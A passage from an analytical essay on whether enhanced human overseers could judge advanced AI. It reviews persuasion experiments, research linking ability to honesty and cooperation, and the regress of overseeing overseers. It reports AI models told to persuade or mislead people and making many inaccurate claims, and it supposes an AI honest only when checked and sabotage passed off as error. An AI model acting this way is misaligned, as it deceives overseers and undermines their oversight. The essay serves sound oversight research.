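| Simple slogan | Less able | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Simple slogan | More able | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Dense argument | Less able | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Dense argument | More able | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Nearly everyone understands the slogan, so ability mainly helps people reject it. Most less able readers don't follow the dense argument, so it can't persuade them. More able readers are three times as likely to follow it and, once they do, only a third less likely to accept it, so they are twice as likely to be persuaded.

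Influence rises with ability as long as reception grows by a larger proportion than yielding shrinks. This can't continue indefinitely, because reception can't exceed 1. If an even more able person followed the dense argument 98% of the time and then accepted it 30% of the time, its influence on them would be 0.29, down from 0.36. McGuire therefore expected people of middling ability to be the easiest to persuade, with the exact level at which persuasion peaks depending on how hard the message is. An enhanced overseer might be well past that peak for arguments written for today's readers, but not for arguments that an advanced AI had written for the overseer.

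In *Self-esteem and intelligence affect influenceability* (1992), Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood combined the results of many older experiments and found that less intelligent people were generally easier to influence. This suggests that yielding mattered more than reception for the messages in those experiments. The data did not let them test whether people of middling intelligence were the easiest to influence. Comparing a low group with a high group can't settle that, because if influence were 0.18 at low ability, 0.36 in the middle and 0.29 at the top, the comparison would show influence rising with ability and miss the fall from the middle to the top. The experiments are also too old to include a persuader that can produce facts on demand and answer every objection.

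### Persuasion by weight of facts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on persuaders of that kind. The experiments had 76,977 participants in the United Kingdom, counting repeat participants each time, or 42,357 different people. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the chats lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

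The researchers also gave the models one of eight strategies, chosen at random. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing both did worse than having no strategy. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims a model made accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among models their developers had already tuned.

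Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to persuade with information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fact-checking rated 62% of them accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. The most persuasive combinations of model and method shifted opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (between six and seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points and contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about one) were inaccurate.

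The false claims themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. Telling a model to make facts up did not make it more persuasive, and conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Inaccuracy seems more like a by-product of making many claims. An overseer therefore can't weaken the case much by catching one false claim, and checking 22 claims would take more than an hour if each took three minutes.

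In McGuire's terms, these conversations resemble the dense argument, the kind of message that ability protects against least. Someone who can follow 22 facts about housing policy has more reasons to change their mind than someone who can follow only four.

This prediction could be wrong for two reasons, and in either case ability would protect people from persuasion. First, a chatbot can rephrase an argument until the listener understands it, which raises reception most among less able people. If their reception of the dense argument rose from 0.30 to 0.80, its influence on them would be 0.48, more than the 0.36 for the abler reader. Second, a long list of facts may impress people who don't understand any of them.

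The main results don't show whether abler people resist persuasion better, because the experiments compared models and methods of persuasion, not people of different ability. But the researchers recorded participants' education and political knowledge, and gave this information to some of the models so they could tailor their arguments. Because the researchers assigned the strategies at random, anyone with the data could check whether the fact-heavy strategy had a larger advantage among better-educated people, as McGuire's theory implies. With about 9,000 people per strategy, and opinions that vary by about 20 points after accounting for starting opinions, comparing the more and less educated halves could detect a difference of less than two points. Education is only a rough measure of ability, but the test would need no new participants.

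Overseers in late 2026 probably face stronger persuaders than these participants did, since the experiments ended in May 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points of persuasion. Retuning a model without making it larger could add more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in tuning were 3.5 points apart.

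### Being moved by good arguments

Overseers should give way to an AI when it is right. Suppose an AI disagrees with three overseers on 200 yes-or-no questions and is right about half of them:

| Overseer | Gives way when the AI is right | Gives way when the AI is wrong | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 85% | 85% | 50% |
| Stubborn | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Discerning | 85% | 20% | 83% |

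If a study measured only how often people were persuaded, the stubborn overseer would score best of the three, despite being no more accurate than the credulous one. Experiments on political opinions have this weakness, because nobody can say how far participants should have changed their minds.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by using questions with correct answers. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", usually an AI told to argue for a particular answer, and answered again. The researchers chose whether that answer was true or false.

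In the first experiment, with 123 American students, the last question was always one the participant felt unsure about, and the AI always disagreed with them. It changed their answer 76% of the time when it argued for the truth and 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants behaved very much like the credulous overseer, and were right 51% of the time before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

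People did better when they had a firm opinion. Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four of their experiments and estimated how much more persuasive the AI was when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. The advantage was about 1 percentage point for participants who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. Most of the advantage came from people who were confident and correct, but even they were persuaded by a false argument about 60% of the time. Confidence helped much less when people were wrong, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

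Ability could protect an overseer from false arguments, since an abler person more often knows the correct answer and has good reason to be sure of it. But if enhanced researchers felt as unsure about a new alignment scheme as these students did about their hardest questions, true and false arguments might persuade them about equally.

People can better resist a false claim if they can check it themselves. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and asked when it is half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, but some of the AI advisers were told to argue for day five. Those advisers conceded in 54% of their conversations, presumably because one step of arithmetic refutes the claim. A more able overseer could refute false claims about harder problems, but should not rely on the AI to concede. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used in the first three experiments, occasionally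 conceded, while GPT-5, used in the fourth, did not concede once in 702 conversations. The researchers had dropped some of the claims that were easiest to refute, including the sourdough one, before the fourth experiment, but GPT-4.5 had sometimes conceded on the remaining questions too.

The fourth experiment also compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions. On the last question, GPT-5 changed 78% of answers when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood. The human advisers changed 65% and 33%. By the arithmetic in the table above, people finished with the right answer about 58% of the time after talking to GPT-5 and 66% after talking to a human. That gap may be partly luck, but it illustrates how a more persuasive adviser can leave people with fewer right answers.

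Some influences, such as flattery, contain no argument for a clever person to refute. The odds that a conversation ended in agreement were about two and a half times as high when the AI flattered the participant in its opening message. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. GPT-5 also flattered people far less than GPT-4.5 did but was still very persuasive.

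### Thinking style and expertise

Two studies appear to contradict each other on whether people with a high need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, are easier to persuade. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that people with a higher need for cognition reported more change of opinion after talking to an AI, as did people who were more agreeable, more extraverted or more trusting of AI. Jones and colleagues (2026) found that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade.

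| | Carrillo and colleagues | Jones and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 770 Italian adults | American psychology students |
| Conversations | Four, a week apart, with ten rounds each | Up to five in one sitting, about six messages each |
| Subject | Climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety | Questions with a correct answer |
| Measure | How much people felt the conversation had altered their views | Whether their answer changed, and how far their confidence moved |
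| Higher need for cognition | More change | Less change |

The difference in measures may explain most of the conflict. Someone who enjoys thinking can feel that a long conversation gave them a lot to consider and still hold the same opinion. Carrillo and colleagues also asked people how strongly they stood by their original arguments, and those ratings changed little from week to week. They advise treating the reports of opinion change as a sense of having been influenced, rather than as a measure of lasting change.

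The tasks differed too. Participants in Italy began by writing at least 50 words about their own view, and the website encouraged them to challenge the AI's mistakes. Doing this for about an hour over a month suits people who like to think, and they probably took in more of what the AI told them. The students' conversations often lasted only a minute or two, so they had less to take in, and their persuasion depended more on whether they accepted it. McGuire's two steps could therefore explain both results, although nobody predicted this.

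Neither result establishes that thoughtful people are better judges of AI arguments. Carrillo and colleagues could not compare changes of opinion on maths anxiety with a right answer, because there was none. The result from Jones and colleagues combines true and false arguments, so people with a high need for cognition may have been more discerning or merely more stubborn. The effect was also small, with the AI succeeding 3.9 percentage points less often for each additional standard deviation of need for cognition. Neither study measured intelligence.

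In the students' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate and more confident in that field, but not clearly harder to persuade. In probability, they seemed slightly easier to persuade.

This is weak evidence about real experts. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", and the students rated themselves. The researchers also chose each person's discussion questions based on that person's confidence, so they compared experts and novices on questions about which both felt similarly sure or unsure. This design leaves out an expert's most obvious advantage, which is being unsure about fewer questions.

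### Following advice without an argument

People sometimes accept an AI's answer when it gives no reasons. Everyone can understand a bare answer, so if McGuire was right, ability should protect people more against bare answers than against dense arguments.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI either just stated an answer or argued for it in a conversation. For the last question, the researchers chose one that the participant had answered correctly and had the AI support the wrong answer. Participants' confidence in their correct answers averaged 95%. A one-line message giving the wrong answer changed 17% of participants' minds, and a conversation changed 42%.

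But arguments also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. On earlier questions, among participants who never learned whether the AI was right, a conversation with the AI changed 81% of answers when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Seeing only the AI's answer changed 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. By the same arithmetic as before, about 67% of participants' answers were correct after a conversation and 47% after seeing only the AI's answer. Hiding an AI's reasoning from overseers would protect them from some bad arguments but also deprive them of good ones.

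Experts also follow bare advice that is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. Experience did protect the radiologists, unlike the students' self-rated expertise, but even the most experienced group's accuracy fell by nearly half. Experience is different from intelligence, and a newly enhanced overseer would have no more experience than before.

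The most direct evidence about intelligence comes from Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), which introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved the kind of puzzles used to measure cognitive reflection and could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with people who had no AI. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the pattern.

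People surrendered more if they had lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), a lower need for cognition or more trust in AI. This supports the proposal better than any of the persuasion experiments do, because the researchers measured intelligence and knew when the AI was wrong. In the quiz by Cefala and colleagues, people with higher IQ scores were more willing to follow a report that was usually right. Together, these results suggest that abler people are somewhat more discerning about advice, and not just more stubborn.

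However, an able person can solve a reflection puzzle alone in a minute and notice that the AI's answer is wrong. The advantage may come from that check rather than from a general resistance to bad advice. Enhancement would let overseers check more of an AI's answers this way, but not its answers to problems they still couldn't solve.

### Warnings and feedback

A short warning can also reduce an AI's influence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that an AI can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can instruct it to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present evidence selectively. All participants then talked to an AI instructed to change their minds. The two experiments, one on housing policy and one on 15 political questions, included 3,208 Americans in total.

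Without a warning, people moved about 8.4 points out of 100 towards the AI's position. Warnings reduced the movement by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no clear difference. General trust in AI hardly fell, so the warning does not seem to have made people suspicious of everything an AI tells them.

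Orchinik and Rand did not test whether people became better at separating good arguments from bad. If a warning halved how often the credulous overseer gave way, from 85% to about 43% of the time for both true and false arguments, that overseer would still be right only half the time. Many professional overseers already know that an AI may try to mislead them, so a warning might affect them less than the public.

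The wording of a warning seems to matter. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but did not mention that it might have a motive to mislead them. The AI still changed most of their answers on questions they were unsure about. Participants who could see that an AI was often wrong were also poor at working out why. After talking to an AI that was wrong on the first four questions, they thought honest error about as likely as deliberate deception, although the AI had been instructed to mislead them. An overseer who mistakes sabotage for honest error will probably correct the errors and keep using the system.

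Telling people whether the AI had been right worked better than the general notice. Without this feedback, an AI that had been wrong on all four earlier questions changed 89% of answers to the last one, practically the same as an AI that had been right every time. In the experiment with feedback, the unreliable AI changed 61%. Among participants who started out confident and correct, feedback reduced the share of answers it changed from 48% to 21%. That 27-point reduction is about as large as the difference one would expect between people seven standard deviations apart in need for cognition.

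Feedback had the opposite effect when the AI had been honest until then. In the same experiment, some participants dealt with an AI that was right on the first four questions and then argued for a falsehood on the fifth. It changed 38% of answers among people who had received no feedback and 67% among those who had learned of its perfect record. The difference is large, though each group had only about 50 people. Trusting the AI more because of its record was sensible, but an AI that was honest only when people could check it would benefit from the same reasoning, and a more intelligent overseer might learn to trust it sooner.

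## Test whether abler people behave more ethically

An overseer who recognizes every misleading argument could still lie about what they found, or use an AI for their own ends. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect higher ability to prevent this. They think modestly enhanced people would keep their ordinary human motives, so their plan requires only that enhancement not damage character. Research on how people with higher cognitive ability already behave is mildly reassuring, but the best of it concerns violence, which is rarely a problem at an AI company.

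### Crime

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, matched the conscription test scores of 700,514 Swedish men with court records up to 2009. Men convicted of a violent crime had scored about 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly 10 IQ points, lower than other men. The share of men with such a conviction fell as scores rose, across the whole range of scores.

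Low scores and violence might both result from a difficult childhood. Allowing for family income, single motherhood and the size of the home town hardly changed the result, but census records miss most of what happens in a family. Frisell and colleagues therefore compared brothers. The coefficients below show how a man's propensity to have a conviction changes with each step up the army's nine-step scale, which is worth about 7.5 IQ points:

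| Comparison | Change per step |
|---|---|
| Unrelated men | −0.19 |
| Half-brothers who grew up apart | −0.16 |
| Half-brothers who grew up together | −0.13 |
| Full brothers | −0.10 |

The link weakens as the men share more of their background. Test error explains part of this, because brothers tend to have similar scores and error makes up a larger share of the difference between them. But Frisell and colleagues calculated that error alone would have weakened the figure for full brothers only to between −0.14 and −0.17. Something that brothers share, perhaps the way their parents raised them, probably explains some of the link, but about half of it remains.

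A man of average ability had roughly a 5.5% chance of a violent conviction. Among unrelated men, the chance for someone 15 IQ points higher was about 2.4%. Comparing full brothers implies about 3.6%, which is a better guide to what raising a person's ability might do. For someone already at 130, another 15 points would lower the chance from about 0.9% to 0.5%, so enhancement would reduce the risk only slightly among the people an AI company would hire.

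Even comparing brothers can't separate the effect of intelligence from that of self-control. Brothers probably differ in impulsiveness about as much as in intelligence, so the less able brother may offend because he is also more impulsive. If so, a treatment that raised IQ but didn't change impulsiveness would not reduce crime.

Court records also miss offenders who are never convicted. Frisell and colleagues suspect that abler offenders are harder to identify and better at deceiving interrogators. If a man who scored 15 points above average were as violent as his brother who scored average, the courts would have to convict him about a third less often to produce the gap. That is conceivable, but earlier researchers reported that low ability is linked about as strongly to offences people admit in surveys as to recorded ones, so differences in detection are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

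It matters more for the offences an overseer might commit. An assault has a victim who can go to the police, whereas a falsified safety test may have no witness. The Swedish figures cover assault, robbery, threats and similar crimes but not fraud, and ability appears less strongly linked to less serious offending. The figures therefore probably overstate how far ability protects against dishonesty at work.

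Official records also link ability with good conduct. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports that economists matched the Swedish enlistment scores of 1.2 million people to their behaviour decades later. They found that logical and verbal scores predicted generosity best. However, abler people also tend to earn more, so donating is a smaller sacrifice for them.

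### Honesty in private

*Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (Ruffle and Tobol, 2016) tested honesty more directly. Each of 427 Israeli soldiers rolled a die in private and reported the number. Each point reported let the soldier leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday. Nobody can prove that a particular soldier lied, but an honest group should average 3.5. Soldiers who had scored at least 52 on the army's entrance assessment, the minimum for officer training, averaged 3.5, while those with lower scores averaged 4.2.

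That assessment measures more than ability. For men, a third of the score came from an interview partly meant to judge honesty, and about a sixth from their school record. Ruffle and Tobol therefore repeated the experiment with 156 civilians in a Jerusalem shopping mall, who earned 10 shekels a point and also took short reasoning tests. Of those who solved none of the three cognitive reflection puzzles, 41.5% claimed to have rolled a six, compared with 7.7% of those who solved all three.

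A fair die lands on six 16.7% of the time, so the best reasoners claimed fewer sixes than honest people would. The high-scoring soldiers also claimed too few, at 12.1%. This may be luck, or some people who rolled a six may have reported a lower number to avoid looking like cheats. An overseer who cares that much about looking honest is reliable only when somebody might become suspicious.

Other experiments do not show the same pattern. Ruffle and Tobol cite one in which neither cognitive reflection nor vocabulary predicted cheating, and another in which people with higher reflection scores cheated more. *Who Cheats?* (Keller and Kiss, 2024) reviews experiments on children and adolescents, in which abler pupils cheated more in Turkey but studies in Switzerland and China found no clear link. Keller and Kiss also gave a die-rolling task to more than 1,000 Hungarian pupils in each of two surveys,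 about seven months apart, and found no consistent relationship between ability and cheating. Surprisingly few of the pupils who took part twice cheated both times, so the researchers think cheating depends more on the situation than on the child.

Adults may be more consistent than schoolchildren, but one experiment with soldiers and a small one with shoppers can't outweigh the rest of the evidence. This research supports at most a weak tendency towards honesty among abler adults.

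Ability might also help indirectly, if abler people think before deciding whether to lie. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis, combined experiments in which researchers pushed some participants to rely on intuition. In data from 12,711 people, intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46% when the lie harmed nobody in particular. With that increase, if 40% of people lie after reflection, 49% would lie on impulse. Intuition had no significant effect when the lie had an identifiable victim.

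The first result is more relevant here, because an overseer who conceals a risk mostly endangers strangers. But making people think for longer is different from making them more intelligent. Lying in these tasks also takes no planning, whereas an overseer who thinks about how to hide a failed safety test may find a better way to hide it.

### Cooperation and self-interest

Economists study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

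| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but two players who both defect get about half as much as two who both cooperate. The researchers gave students at a British university a reasoning test, then put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups without telling them why. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner, and when a game ended, players got a new partner. The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers and stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

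Abler and less able students were about equally likely to agree that they cooperated because it was right, or because it made them feel nice. The less able students more often broke off a run of mutual cooperation to gain 2 extra points, and lost far more points as a result. When a partner defected, the abler students were, if anything, quicker to retaliate.

Thinking ahead about one's own interest is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose a partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. Betraying them gains 2 points at once but loses 23 in every later round. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, three more rounds follow on average, so the betrayal loses an average of 69 points later. If the partner instead always defects, opening with cooperation loses 13 points. A purely selfish player should therefore open by cooperating if there is more than a 16% chance that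 the partner will reciprocate.

If the chance of another round is only 50%, one more round follows on average and the threshold rises to 38%. If the current round is certain to be the last, defecting earns more whatever the partner does. Proto and colleagues also ran the game with a 50% chance of another round, and the abler groups lost most of their advantage. Apart from one unusual session, cooperation was low among both high and low scorers.

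An ordinary overseer will need their colleagues, employer and reputation next year, so honesty is usually in their interest. An overseer who gained control of AI systems that could replace those colleagues and prevent retaliation would have much less to lose by betraying people. Someone who cooperated out of foresight would notice the change, and an abler person might notice it sooner. Nothing in this experiment indicates that abler people are more likely to cooperate because it is right, which would keep them cooperating even then.

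The abler players did not exploit weaker ones, though. In sessions that mixed high and low scorers without revealing who was who, the earnings of both groups rose and converged. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players roughly how their partner had scored. Players who knew they had scored higher were about 12 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating, and their partners earned less as a result. The larger the difference in scores, the less the players trusted each other.

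In a second game, two players had to agree on one of two outcomes or get nothing. Each outcome paid 48 points to one player and 25 to the other. Once they knew the scores, abler players held out for the outcome that paid them more about 6 percentage points more often. They gained nothing by it, because pairs also failed to agree more often. When the researchers cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12, the abler players stopped doing this. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that they were discouraged because the less able player had more reason to resist.

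Enhanced overseers and the people who worked with them would know about the enhancement. These students were playing for about 12 euros, and their differences in ability were too small to notice in casual conversation. Even so, the abler ones trusted their partners less and tried to get their own way when they expected the other person to give in.

### Values and dark traits

Ability could also change what people care about. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, surveyed two samples totalling 1,320 people. Their questionnaire was based on moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to six intuitive concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. In both samples, people who scored higher on verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning endorsed all six less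 strongly. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, describes the associations as modest and nearly identical in the two samples.

Analytical people may distrust their moral intuitions and so hold fewer convictions on instinct. Another explanation is that people differ in how readily they agree with statements of any kind, and analytical people may be less likely to agree strongly. If agreement always counts as a stronger value, this reluctance would make their morality look weaker on every scale. The uniform result fits this second explanation at least as well as the first.

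An overseer who cares less about loyalty and authority may be more willing to report an employer who hides a dangerous test result. But caring less about harm to others would be a serious defect, and abler people's questionnaire answers also showed slightly less concern about harm.

Other questionnaires measure the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* combined 48 samples and found no consistent relation between these traits and intelligence. This supports neither the "evil genius" idea that the traits become more common with intelligence nor the rival hypothesis that less able people manipulate others to compensate for their disadvantage. A later meta-analysis of 143 studies, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, came to much the same conclusion, except that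 abler people tended to score slightly lower on the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy, which fits the Swedish crime figures.

Questionnaires are useful for comparing what large groups say they value, but manipulative people can lie on them, and clever people can easily guess which answers look good. For example, the answers Ruffle and Tobol's civilians gave about their own honesty did not predict the die rolls they reported, and 18% contradicted themselves when asked nearly the same question twice. Some who lied about the die presumably lied on the questionnaire too.

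If the dark traits are unrelated to ability, enhanced people would have them about as often as everyone else. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation about modest enhancement. It also means an able group will include some ruthless people, who will be better than most at hiding their ruthlessness.

### Skill at moral reasoning

If better reasoning leads to better conduct, people who study ethics for a living should behave unusually well. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared American ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other subjects. They asked the professors about behavior such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers, and checked some answers against records or direct tests.

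Ethicists held stricter views on some questions, but they didn't behave clearly better than both other groups on any question. About 60% thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was wrong, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

Everyone in the study was a professor, so it provides little evidence about the effect of intelligence. It does suggest that among very able people, extra skill in moral argument makes little difference to everyday behaviour.

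That skill does not even make moral judgements stable. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of similar dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person could save five lives by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. In its counterpart, they could save five by diverting the trolley onto a track where it would kill one. People who read about the push first tended to judge the diversion more harshly. The order influenced philosophers at least as much as anyone else, and also affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. The effect persisted in a 2015 follow-up, in which Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers to take their time and consider how they would have answered if the wording or order had been different.

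Someone who drafts rules for an AI after considering a few hard cases could therefore write different rules depending on which case came first, and then defend them skilfully. Greater intelligence might not lead overseers to the same rules, either. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) found in three studies that intelligence was unrelated to whether people approve of sacrificing one person to save several.

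Moral argument sometimes does change behaviour. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned about 1,300 university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or an unrelated topic. Campus receipts showed that the share of larger food purchases containing meat then fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the other. Some students in the meat-ethics group had also watched a video about factory farming, so the argument may not explain the whole drop. Changing what one eats is also very different from giving up power or money.

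### Does cognitive enhancement need moral enhancement?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that cognitive enhancement could make catastrophe more likely, first in *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity* (2008) and then in the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They start from the premise that harming people is easier than helping them. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians on a given day, but few could save as many lives. Science increases the harm that one person can do, and cognitive enhancement would speed up science and increase the number of people able to misuse it. Human altruism and sense of justice evolved in small groups and extend poorly to strangers and future generations. If even a tiny share of people want to cause a catastrophe, giving more people the means to do so raises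 the risk.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that this counts against cognitive enhancement unless it is combined with moral enhancement. They define moral enhancement as strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, perhaps with drugs or genetic changes. They admit that cognitive enhancement also has benefits and do not try to decide whether these outweigh the drawbacks.

John Harris, another philosopher, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better reasoning is the main route to better morals. He argued that doing good requires working out what is good, and that strong feelings are a poor guide. A person may feel deep sympathy and still choose a policy that hurts the people they want to help. Harris also argued that hatreds such as racism rest partly on false beliefs, which education and reasoning can correct. He feared that directly altering moral emotions could take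 away people's freedom to choose badly, and he thought choosing well would have little merit without that freedom.

The evidence on prejudice partly supports Harris. *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes* analysed British data on 15,874 people and found that lower intelligence in childhood predicted more racism in adulthood. But conservative ideology largely accounted for the link, so it may reflect the political circles people move in more than any ability to spot false beliefs. Abler people are also not more tolerant of everyone. *Cognitive ability, but not cognitive reflection, predicts expressing greater political animosity* found that they expressed more hostility towards political opponents.

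The experiments on intuitive lying also support Harris, as do the students who bought less meat. The ethics professors are harder for him to explain. He can answer that philosophers' training is narrow, or that it has improved their moral knowledge even if it hasn't changed their behaviour, but an overseer has to act on what they know.

The Swedish figures allow a rough test of Persson and Savulescu's argument. Suppose that only people with an IQ above 160 can design a particular weapon. A 7-point rise in everyone's IQ would multiply their number by about six. If willingness to use the weapon fell as much as the brother comparison implies for violent crime, it would drop by only about 18%. There would then be nearly five times as many people both able and willing. Violent convictions are a crude stand-in for the wish to cause a catastrophe, and six times as many people could also work on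 defences. But the example shows that Persson and Savulescu's argument can work even if greater ability improves people's conduct, as long as it increases their power faster.

Persson and Savulescu's remedy has less support. They mention oxytocin, a hormone that an early experiment linked to greater trust, but a larger repeat in 2020 found no overall effect on trust. No drug reliably makes people more just. For now, the practical alternative is to choose people who already have good character, which the proposal also relies on.

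Enhancing a few overseers would give fewer people the ability to do harm than enhancing a whole population, but overseers also get much of their power from their post. If one in a hundred people would abuse such a post, a team of twenty has about an 18% chance of including at least one abuser. If enhancement made abuse a third less likely, roughly the effect of 15 IQ points on violent crime, the chance would still be about 13%. An enhanced abuser would also be more likely to succeed, which could easily cancel the improvement.

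### Power and misconduct

Whether holding power makes people behave worse is a separate question, and laboratory experiments have not answered it reliably. Psychologists have often tried to make participants feel powerful by asking them to recall controlling somebody or to stand in an expansive pose. A larger repeat of the best-known posing experiment found that the pose changed how powerful people felt but not how they acted. Research on social status is similarly unreliable. Keller and Kiss cite work in which higher-status drivers broke more rules. Results among young people are mixed. Richer pupils cheated more in Turkey, children of university-educated mothers cheated less in India, and parents' education made no difference in Switzerland.

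Experiments that give people real control over money are more informative. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide payments between themselves and their followers. Some options paid the leader more but reduced the group's total. Among 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers or more discretion. In a second experiment, which followed leaders over time, those who had scored as more honest took less at first, but power affected them too.

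Records from public life also show that people misuse office more when they have less to fear. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used audits of Brazilian towns that the government had picked by lottery. Mayors who could stand for re-election misappropriated 27% less money than mayors in their final term. The gap remained when Ferraz and Finan compared final-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election, so a difference in political talent doesn't seem to explain it.

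Diplomats at the United Nations in New York could once ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) showed in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* that diplomats from more corrupt countries ran up more unpaid tickets. When the city began removing offenders' diplomatic plates in 2002, violations fell by about 98%.

None of these studies establishes whether intelligence changes how people respond to power. Diplomats are mostly well educated, and many passed competitive examinations for their jobs. Yet when they faced no penalty for unpaid parking tickets, those from some countries left none unpaid, while those from the worst offender averaged more than 200 each per year. High ability evidently didn't keep all of them honest, and the norms of their home countries seem to have mattered a great deal.

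Sweden could provide a more direct test, because economists there have already matched politicians to their scores on the military's enlistment ability tests to study who enters politics. Adding records of audits and convictions would show whether abler politicians abuse office less. Comparing politicians with their brothers would remove some of the influence of family. The records would still miss undetected abuse, and the ablest politicians would probably be the best at avoiding detection.

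## Decide who would oversee the enhanced overseers

If enhanced overseers would be about as likely as other capable people to abuse their position, ordinary people would have to watch them, whether as voters, ministers, directors or less capable colleagues. But the case for enhancement starts from the claim that ordinary people cannot judge a system much more capable than themselves. If that is true, they would also struggle to judge enhanced overseers, who would be much more capable than them too. Appointing even more capable people to watch the overseers would not solve this, because someone would then have to watch those people.

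### What the regress objection needs

The objection has four premises:

1. Ordinary people cannot reliably judge an advanced AI, because it is abler than they are.
2. The gap in ability causes this difficulty by itself, whatever kind of mind is on the other side.
3. Enhanced overseers would be far enough above ordinary people to create a similar gap.
4. Nobody can safely give people authority without being able to judge their work directly.

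Anyone who rejects the first premise has little reason to enhance anybody. Denying that the gap would be wide also has a drawback, because overseers whom ordinary people can still judge may not be capable enough to judge a superintelligence. The more promising replies deny that ability alone causes the problem, or that trust requires direct judgement.

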